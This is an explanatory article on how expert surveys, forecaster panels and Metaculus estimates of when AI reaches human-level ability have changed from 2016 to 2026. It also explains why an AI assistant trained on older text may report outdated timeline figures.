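# Keeping AI assistants' answers on AI timelines up to date with expert opinion

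## What timeline forecasts measure and why an assistant's knowledge of them ages

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Several organizations collect such forecasts from AI researchers, economists and people with good forecasting records. Many people now ask AI assistants about the results. An assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on text collected up to a certain date. Experts have kept changing their forecasts since that date, so the assistant can give an answer that was once correct but is now out of date.

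Take the question "When do experts expect human-level AI?" Someone who asked it in December 2026 could get any of these years, each with a respectable source behind it:

- 2042. Researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave even odds that by then machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They answered in December 2024 and the results came out in September 2026, according to a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).
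- 2098. This comes from the same survey, but the question was about automating every occupation.
- 2050. This is the median among experts on a standing panel who answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It assumes that the event happens before 2100 at all.
- 2032. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had arrived at this year by August 2025 for a "general AI system", on the page of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

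An assistant might also say 2047, which was researchers' answer to the first of these questions in October 2023. Pages reporting that figure are still online. The user hasn't specified which experts or which threshold they mean, so the question gives no basis for choosing among the five years. Each figure also reflects opinion only in the weeks when people gave it.

### HLMI, FAOL and AGI

The 2042 and 2098 figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The earlier year is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 round, defines HLMI as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents leave aside tasks where being human is the point,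 such as sitting on a jury. They also assume that science continues without major disruption, and the instructions include "think feasibility, not adoption". An HLMI year is therefore not a forecast of when people will lose their jobs, since the machines could exist before most workplaces use them. The core of the definition dates from the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), so results can be compared between rounds.

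Full automation of labor (FAOL) is defined by occupations rather than tasks. An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when that holds for all occupations. In every round, respondents put FAOL decades later than the task-based milestone, even though the two are nearly the same event in principle. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

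Grace and colleagues do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ so much, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents have to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated, which may make full automation seem harder. Some may also take "occupation" to include physical work, or may be forecasting adoption despite the instructions. Whatever the cause, an assistant that confuses the two terms will be off by half a century.

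Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no fixed definition. For the 2050 figure, the Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. This definition is looser than HLMI because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than the person, but stricter in that the system has to be on sale.

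The Metaculus question uses different criteria again. Manifold's prediction-market copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, lists them. One is that a single unified system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine.

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" means very little without a definition of AGI. Under a loose enough definition, the date can even be in the past. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them said it already exists.

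### Medians and distributions

Each year in the opening list marks a 50% point, which is only a small part of a forecast. A careful forecaster has a probability for each year that the event will have happened by then. This probability starts small and rises over time, and the whole curve is called a distribution. Three points show its rough shape: the years by which the forecaster sees a 10%, 50% (the median), and 90% chance that the event has happened. Here are two invented groups of experts.

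| | 10% year | Median | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2029 | 2045 | 2110 |
| Group B | 2039 | 2045 | 2054 |

A headline would read the same for both groups, but Group A gives a 10% chance that the event happens by 2029 and a 10% chance that it still hasn't happened by 2110, while Group B nearly rules out both. Someone deciding what to study, or what to regulate this year, needs the 10% year at least as much as the median.

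AI Impacts gets such points in two ways. Half of the ESPAI respondents name the years by which they think an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half give probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that respondents given fixed dates put a 50% chance on HLMI within 34 years, compared with 17 years for the rest. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. It then fits a smooth curve through each person's three points and averages the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) notes that both steps require judgment.

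Averaging also hides whether experts disagree with each other or are each unsure. Three experts who give 90%, 50% and 10% for arrival by 2045 disagree sharply, but their average is the same as that of three unsure experts who each say 50%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the standing panel's forecasts, across all its questions, to each expert's own doubt and half to disagreement between experts.

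An assistant can also misstate a forecast by leaving out its condition. The panel's median year of 2050 applies only if a majority of panelists agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The unconditional probability by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of 80%. The experts' conditional 75% year is 2065, which works out to an unconditional 60%. Even odds fall between those years, probably in the late 2050s, so an assistant that omits the condition makes the experts sound several years more bullish than they are. This estimate is rough because it treats medians from separate questions as if one person had given them all.

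### Surveys, panels and community forecasts

The ESPAI is a one-off survey that AI Impacts has repeated. For each round, the organizers write to every author they can reach from a set of top publication venues. In 2023 they wrote to around 20,000 people, and 15% took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers keep the invitation vague about the subject, pay respondents, and show each person only a random share of the questions. The rounds range from 352 respondents in 2016 to 2,778 in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

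This effort produces a large sample whose selection anyone can inspect, but it is slow. The answers from December 2024 were 21 months old when they were published. Publication dates can also mislead, because the date that matters is the fieldwork date, when people answered. The 2023 round appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in 2025, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* states that the respondents answered in October 2023. A reader who goes by the journal's date will mistake their opinions for 2025 ones.

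The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record). Each month they answer a new set of questions, and sometimes they repeat an old one. In one such repeat, the institute could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with those they had given nine months earlier. A shift in that group's answers means people changed their minds, whereas a shift between two ESPAI rounds could partly reflect differences in who replied.

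Some LEAP questions ask panelists to predict what the panel will later say, so the answers are not quite probabilities that the event will happen. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded its report after critics objected that it had blurred this distinction.

Anyone can take part in a community forecast. Metaculus combines its users' predictions into one running distribution, which changes whenever enough of them revise. In August 2025 the "general AI" question had 1,741 forecasters and a median of July 2032. By the end of October the median was June 2033, according to a listing on the page of a related question by Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user. A figure from such a site should therefore be given with its day, or at least its month. Forecasters also have to consider how the question will be resolved. Metaculus' *When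 will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, which has a lower bar, can be settled by a public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers, and the question's author and two AI experts vote on disputes. The main advantage of community forecasts is speed, but many of the forecasters are not experts in the sense the user probably meant.

The dates 2042 and 2050 don't show that experts have pushed their forecasts back since 2024, because different people answered different questions. Only a comparison within one source can show movement. None of these groups has a record of successfully forecasting this particular event. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it, and AI Impacts calls the answers rough estimates. Expert opinion may therefore be wrong even when an assistant reports it accurately.

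### Training, cutoffs and retrieval

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next piece of text in many documents. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct continuation a little more likely. Nobody enters facts one at a time. If many documents state that AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047, the adjusted weights make "2047" a more likely continuation of similar wording. They won't link that forecast to the date it was made unless the documents regularly included that date. A result that journalists and bloggers repeated for two years will usually affect the weights more than a newer one that appeared on only a few pages before data collection stopped.

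A study of a neighboring subject offers some evidence of this echo. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models without web access the ESPAI question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of power. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo the training data, including published expert polls. That seems right to me, though the experiment did not trace any answer to a document.

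The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, the training data contains nothing. What the model has learned about a given subject often dates from earlier. Suppose a model with a cutoff of June 2026 answers our question in December 2026. The 2024 ESPAI results came out in September 2026, so its training data cannot include them, and the newest full round it could have learned from is the one of October 2023. Its answer would be 2047, based on opinions more than three years old, even though its cutoff was only six months earlier. The delays add up because it takes time to analyze and publish researchers' answers, then to collect text and train a model, and people go on using that model for months or years.

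Retrieval is the obvious way around this. The assistant's software turns the user's question into a search, fetches documents from the web or a stored collection, and places passages from them in the model's input alongside the question before the model answers. An answer can then be as recent as the newest page the search finds, but it can also be based on an older page that ranks first. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the forecast of 2047 remains there even when a retrieved passage gives 2042, and the next conversation starts from the old knowledge unless the software searches again.

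### Fairness between views

An outdated figure is a factual error, and in some assistants it also leads to unfair treatment of some views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes Overton pluralism, in which a model gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train even a small model to do this. For AI timelines, expert opinion is the natural basis for deciding which answers are reasonable, so the range will be out of date if the assistant relies on an old distribution of expert views. If experts have moved toward earlier dates, the assistant will present people who expect AI soon as outliers and treat a position that experts have largely left as the middle ground. The range can also be too narrow. In Kauk's test, the middle 90% of models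 put the risk between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. A user who consulted several of those models would have inferred a consensus that the researchers do not have.

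## How fast expert and forecaster opinion moved from 2020 to 2024

AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI hardly changed between 2016 and the summer of 2022, but over the next 14 months the forecast date became 13 years earlier. The longest record of these forecasts is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), whose questions have stayed nearly the same since 2016. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance that each milestone would be feasible.

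| When researchers answered | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June 12 to August 3, 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 5 to 24, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for 2016, 2022 and 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, the 2016 head count from AI Impacts, and the 2024 dates from Portfolio.

The 2022 survey's date for HLMI is sometimes given as 2059 instead of 2060. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved the date to 2060, as Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote. Portfolio still gave 2059 in 2026. An assistant that says 2059 is repeating an earlier calculation from the same survey answers.

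From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved by one year. It then moved 13 years in about 14 months (roughly 11 years per year) and another 5 years in the next 14 months (a little over 4 years per year). Someone who had memorized the 2022 result was therefore off by 13 years by the autumn of 2023 and by 18 years by the end of 2024.

The early end of the distribution moved much less. In 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, and in 2023 by 2027, a shift of two years compared with 13 for the 50% year. For FAOL, the 10% year was later in 2023 than in 2016, even though the 50% year was earlier.

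### Dates and waits

Reports of the ESPAI describe changes in forecasts either by the predicted date or by the number of years until that date. AI Impacts wrote in 2022 that the HLMI timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. The wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the passage of time, and the predicted date had moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059. Portfolio likewise describes the wait as falling from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the passage of time, and the other 19 come from researchers changing their forecasts.

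Waits are still worth working out, because they put the two milestones on a common scale.

| Round | Years until HLMI | Years until FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 120 |
| 2022 | 37 | 142 |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 |
| 2024 | 18 | 74 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected waits for FAOL and HLMI both shrank by about 35%. The FAOL forecast looks much less stable when the change is measured in years, because its date moved 48 years earlier and the HLMI date 13. AI Impacts described this change as a drop of one to five decades, and most of that range comes from FAOL being so much further away to begin with. In the next round, the waits shrank by 20% and 25%.

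The changes from 2016 to 2022 are harder to interpret because the expected wait for HLMI fell by 18% while the expected wait for FAOL rose by 18%. If the two milestones are nearly the same event, researchers became both more optimistic and more pessimistic about its timing.

### How thousands of answers become one year

Nobody has to have answered "2047" for 2047 to be the result. The curve that AI Impacts fits to each respondent's three points is a gamma distribution, one of a family of curves that start at zero, rise, and level off toward 100%. Two numbers fix the exact curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis. The software picks the pair that makes this sum as small as possible:

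(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's three probabilities, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the matching times, and F(t) is the height of the fitted curve at time t. Once every respondent has a curve, AI Impacts takes the plain average of all the curves at each year:

A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The headline year is when A(t) reaches 50%. AI Impacts calls the result an equal mixture because every respondent's curve has the same weight.

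Averaging respondents' probabilities works better than averaging their years because some respondents answer "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years in the 2023 round. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median respondent expects even odds of FAOL in 70 years, while the mean is around 784,000 years. In an average of probabilities, "never" counts as roughly 0% in each year of interest, so it distorts the result far less.

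Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how much these choices matter. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points but usually not through three. Most of the fits are acceptable, but more than 15% are extremely poor. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cuts the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Even so, the aggregate hardly moved when Adamczewski changed the fitting rule to penalize such errors, or used more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

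The method of averaging matters more. Respondents' mean probability of FAOL within 50 years was about 25%, but the median was 10%, because a minority with high probabilities pulls the mean up. For the distant future, a minority of doubters pulls it down instead. Using the median therefore makes the aggregate curve start lower, end higher and climb more steeply in between, which makes experts look more certain about the timing. The year in which the curve reaches 50% stays about the same. Adamczewski uses the median, but with very low confidence that it is an improvement.

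The biggest change comes mainly from pooling the survey's questions, not from curves. Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and gives their answers equal weight. The 50% year for automating "all tasks or occupations" is then 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The same survey can therefore yield a headline year of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on which answers are included.

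The pooled forecast combines widely differing answers. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the experts gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points of the distribution and never the 50% year alone, which is good advice for an assistant too.

All of this limits how precisely anyone can state the level of expert opinion, but it is less of a problem for measuring change. Grace and colleagues used the same kind of curve and averaging for 2022 and 2023, so a quirk of the method should push both estimates in much the same direction.

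### Is the drop between 2022 and 2023 real?

A fall of 13 years in 14 months is large enough to question, especially because AI Impacts changed whom it invited. In 2022 it invited a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it invited everyone it could reach who had published at those conferences or in ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI or the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. If researchers from the added venues expected HLMI sooner, the forecast date would have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind.

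Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had opinions very similar to those of the full sample, so the new venues do not explain the change.

The larger sample doesn't explain the shift toward earlier dates either, because adding respondents makes an average less noisy without pushing it earlier. Chance could still have produced an unusual group in one of the rounds, so Grace and colleagues ran Yuen's test, which compares two averages after setting aside the most extreme answers, on the respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities. It gave p = .0001 for HLMI and p = .0052 for FAOL, meaning that differences this large would be rare if opinion had stayed the same.

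The other half of the respondents answered in a fixed-date format, which produces later forecasts. Even so, they put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

Response bias is a more serious worry. Only 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2022, and 15% in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. A low response rate is normal for a mailing of this size (Grace and colleagues cite an analysis that would predict about 10%), but it can still bias the results.

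In a 2023 pilot, AI Impacts offered one group $50 and another nothing. Many more people in the paid group replied, so it then paid everyone. It also kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI's future would not be overrepresented. That seems to have worked reasonably well, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, and most demographic groups responded at similar rates.

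None of this proves that the 85% who didn't respond think like the 15% who did. But this bias would distort the size of the shift only if it changed between the rounds. If enthusiasts were equally overrepresented in 2022 and 2023, both forecast dates would be too early, but the difference between them would still hold.

The bias may have changed between the two rounds, since ChatGPT came out in between and may have altered who chose to answer a survey about AI. Completion rates also differed, for unexplained reasons: 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, compared with 73% in 2022. But a change in who answered would have to be enormous to explain the full 13-year shift. In the preprint by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. Even replacing a sample that had no such respondents with one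 made up entirely of them would therefore move the date by only about 11 years, and the actual change in the sample was nowhere near that large. Some unmeasured trait could matter more than geography, but it would need to divide researchers even more sharply and to have become much more or less common among respondents in 14 months.

The wording of the questions hardly changed between survey rounds, and AI Impacts kept an old mistake so the rounds would stay comparable. Respondents who give probabilities for fixed dates see 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, while the last date in the other questions is 50 years.

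### What happened to the individual tasks

If researchers really had come to expect faster progress, their forecasts should have moved earlier for narrower tasks as well as for one abstract milestone, and most did. The 2022 and 2023 rounds both included 32 such tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling LEGO from instructions. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average 50% year came forward by 1.0 year. Forecasts for all four occupations in the survey also moved earlier.

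The one-year shift is much smaller than the 13-year one, but respondents expected most of these tasks within a decade, so the dates had much less room to move. Fourteen months had also passed, so a date one year earlier means a wait more than two years shorter. For a task that was six or seven years off in 2022, that is again a cut of about a third. The forecasts for individual tasks are noisier, since each had only around 250 estimates, and a considerable number of tasks (11) moved later. Still, the task forecasts are broadly in line with the headline result.

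Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with the 2016 survey, forecasts for 15 had moved later, as had forecasts for three of the four occupations (all except AI researcher). Researchers in 2023 thus expected many individual tasks to take longer than the 2016 respondents had, even though they expected everything together to take less time. Part of the shift may have been unavoidable, because if respondents in 2016 expected a machine to do something by 2020 and it didn't, the forecast had to move later. That can't fully explain the shift for a distant milestone such as automating surgery.

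The 2024 survey makes the drop more believable because its forecast moved five years further in the same direction. If an odd sample had produced the 2023 result, the 2024 forecast should have moved back toward 2060. The 2024 survey has its own weaknesses, though. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The organizers also think the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

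Researchers who publish at these venues very probably changed their minds a lot between 2022 and 2023. It is much less certain whether the true shift was 13 years or, say, 9.

### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random (in 2023 it analyzed 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL), so differences in who answered can't explain gaps this large. They must come from the wording and the surrounding questions.

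The effect is strong in the raw answers. In 2023, the median answer was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) within 50 years.

Strictly speaking, the order is backwards, since HLMI implies FAOL. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is a very high bar, since it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks and requires machines to be both better and cheaper. Respondents who took those words literally should have given HLMI the later date, but many probably had something looser in mind, perhaps a machine that is generally as capable as a person.

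Of the explanations that Grace and colleagues suggest, the HLMI question's assumption of undisrupted science is the easiest to quantify. Suppose this assumption accounted for the whole gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, and that a major disruption would rule out full automation for decades. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, respondents gave FAOL a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI, with the assumption, slightly more than 50%. For both forecasts to be right, the chance of no major disruption would have to be about 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. Researchers would have to think it more likely than not that war or some other disaster will wreck science by mid-century. A few may think so, but it is hard to believe that the typical respondent does, so the assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

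Another suggestion is that "occupation" makes people think of physical work. The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last automated are some indirect evidence against this. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. If respondents saw physical work as the main obstacle, building or repair trades ought to be near the top, but they aren't in the top five. Respondents seem to have thought of difficult, highly trained work, often their own.

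That fits the idea that naming particular jobs makes full automation feel further away. It is easier to agree that machines will someday do "every task" than to picture them outdoing every mathematician. But none of these surveys has tested this by asking about FAOL with and without the questions that precede it.

For a third estimate, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own areas of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in them, then extrapolated that pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This favors the HLMI date somewhat, although a projection for one area of AI is weak evidence of when the slowest area will catch up, and the calculation doesn't account for any acceleration.

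FAOL dates also swing widely because the FAOL curve is so flat that small changes in opinion move the date by years. In Adamczewski's rerun, the curve takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, which it reaches in 2110 (the published figure is 2116), while the HLMI curve takes 16 years, from 2031 to 2047. A change of one percentage point in average opinion therefore moves the date by about two years for FAOL and half a year for HLMI. Above 50%, the FAOL curve is flatter still and does not reach 80% until 2843. Opinion on FAOL is also polarized, with one large group of respondents near 0% for the year 2100 and another near 100%. The 50% year falls between these groups, so it can move by decades when a few people switch from one to the other.

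Most people never hear about the later date, 2116 for FAOL. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for either milestone, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but the imbalance predates the 2023 survey. AI Impacts admitted in 2022 that its 2059 figure was "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers, which it had not yet analyzed. Language model training data drawn from this literature will include the 2047 date for HLMI far more often than 2116.

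### Metaculus

Metaculus users can change their forecasts on any day, so the site should show when opinion changed. Two of its long-running questions are easy to confuse. Question 3479 is about when a "weakly general" AI system will be publicly known. Question 5121 is about "general AI" and has stricter criteria, including a two-hour Turing test. Forecasters should expect the weaker system sooner, so anyone who compares a 2020 figure from question 5121 with a 2024 figure from question 3479 will see a much earlier date even if no forecaster has changed their mind.

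For the stricter question, Grace and colleagues give a median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. They looked up the 2025 figure on January 21, so it reflects opinion at the end of 2024 fairly well. The 2039 figure comes with a literature review dated January 2023. If the figure dates from then too, the median moved eight years earlier in about two years.

The earlier history is less well documented. According to a forum comment, the Metaculus median was at a low of 2032 in August 2020 and had reached 2047 by October 2021. This is one person's report, and the figures belong in the same series only if they are for question 5121. The combined figures would look like this.

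| Date | Median | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 |
| 2023 | 2039 | 16 |
| January 2025 | 2031 | 6 |

On these numbers, the forecasters' median first moved 15 years later in 14 months, about as fast as the ESPAI respondents' median would later move in the other direction. It then moved back, and by January 2025 it was only one year from where it had been in August 2020. Part of the early swing may be due to the small number of forecasters, since a few people can move the median of a new question a long way. Either way, it would be misleading to say that forecasters have steadily brought their dates forward since 2020.

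The often-quoted fall in Metaculus forecasts "from 50 years to five" is also difficult to reproduce. The end point is roughly right for question 5121, whose median was six years away in January 2025. But 50 years from 2020 is 2070, well past both the low of 2032 and the later high of 2047. The 50 may come from another date or from the weakly general question. It may also be a mean rather than a median, since these forecasts have a long tail of very late dates that can pull the mean decades past the median, as the "never" answers do in the ESPAI. An assistant should not cite the fall as a measure of how fast opinion moved unless it knows the question, the date and the type of average.

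The shift toward earlier dates after 2021 is better supported because the ESPAI shows it too, but the sizes of the two shifts are not comparable. Metaculus users were already forecasting 2039 when the most recent survey of researchers at the time gave 2060, so they had less room to move earlier. They were also forecasting a public demonstration by a single system, while the researchers were forecasting machines that beat people at everything.

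### Other forecasters of the period

Grace and colleagues list other forecasts from these years. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, gave a median of 2060 in 2021. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, gave 2040 in 2022, and the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 2043 in 2023. Some of these forecasts are for AGI and others are for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale, possibly without any one system being general. Still, some serious people were forecasting dates around 2040 before the ESPAI respondents came close to that. An assistant that reported only the survey in 2022 would have missed a substantial part of informed opinion.

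Estimates from formal models varied even more than people's. Those based on comparisons with biological brains and evolution had a median of 2052. Other models gave dates after 2100, and one that counts the insights still missing from AI research gave a date after the year 3000. People who relied on judgment may have rejected the models' assumptions or paid more attention to recent progress.

Good forecasters and subject experts can differ greatly at the same moment. In 2022, the organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%, about eight times as much. Nuclear and biological specialists said 2%, and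 the general experts 4.75%.

The superforecasters' low risk estimate can't be converted into a year, because a person can think AGI is safe and still expect it soon. But the gap between their estimate and the experts' means that forecasters in 2022 had no single view of advanced AI for an assistant to report. The wording of the question had an even larger effect than expertise. When the tournament's organizers asked college graduates the extinction question in two ways, one of which included examples of the odds of other rare events, the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million.

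## Choosing sources that are both expert and current

As of December 2026, no group of forecasters is both broad and up to date. The ESPAI has by far the largest sample of AI researchers, but its respondents last answered two years ago. LEAP panelists answer new questions every month, but the Forecasting Research Institute chooses the panelists and repeats questions only occasionally. Metaculus medians can change overnight, but anyone can contribute to them. Prominent individuals can publish a new forecast within days of important news, but each forecast represents only one person's view.

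A source's age matters more than usual now. On November 5, 2026, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that the AI company Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) covers the estimate, which led several well-known forecasters to move their dates years earlier. Nobody who answered the ESPAI or the last LEAP question about AGI had seen this estimate.

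### The LEAP panel in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute ran Wave 8 of the panel from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

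Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 removes the condition.

| Experts' forecast | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| By 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An unconditional 50% corresponds to a conditional 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the matching year is about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or roughly 2057. The superforecasters' unconditional chance by 2047 is also about 40%. Panelists might also take a while to agree after the system appears, so some of them may expect AGI itself a little before the year they gave.

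The institute also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (credit cards, for example), level 8 one of the century (electricity) and level 9 one of the millennium (agriculture). Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Fifteen percent of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. Overall, the panel came to expect modestly more from AI over those nine months.

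Another of the panel's forecasts was almost out of date before the survey closed. METR rates AI models by their time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. At 80% success, the best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

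The experts' longer-range forecast, which gave even odds that a model would reach 8 hours by 2030, looks strange beside this. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the rest of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.4 to 8 hours by 2030 means doubling only about every two and a half to three years. These are medians from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert held both views. As a group, though, the experts seem to have expected a fast trend to slow sharply, and it hadn't by November. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

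### Metaculus

Metaculus users expect "general AI" about two decades before LEAP experts expect AGI. Sometime between July and October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was November 8, 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival by late March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The median for a "weakly general" system was September 3, 2027. Both medians come from a listing on the page for Anthony's question, and nearly 2,000 people had answered each question. The figures predate December, and opinion may have shifted again after METR's November report.

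Forecasters on Metaculus give a three-in-four chance of AGI by 2036, while LEAP's experts don't reach a one-in-four chance until 2039. Part of this gap must come from the definitions, since LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and the Metaculus system only has to pass a set of tests. The rest probably comes from who takes part. People who choose to forecast AGI on a public website may be more inclined to expect it soon. Forecasting skill does not seem to explain the gap, since LEAP's superforecasters are highly skilled and gave a later year than its experts, 2047.

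An assistant that reports the latest median also reports its short-term swings. In February 2025, users on the Metaculus page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* put weakly general AI in October 2027 and general AI in July 2032. In October 2025, the weakly general median on Anthony's question was still October 2027. By June 2026 it had moved to June 2028, according to a later listing for that question, and within a few months it was back in 2027. Someone who checked in June would have concluded that forecasters were becoming more cautious. The date for general AI moved about two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 in late October 2025 to November 2030 less than a year later.

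### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a small research group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its members revise their forecasts every few months and explain why, so they are about as current as any source can be, and their changes of direction are easy to follow.

The AI Futures Project first moved its forecasts later. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before that point.

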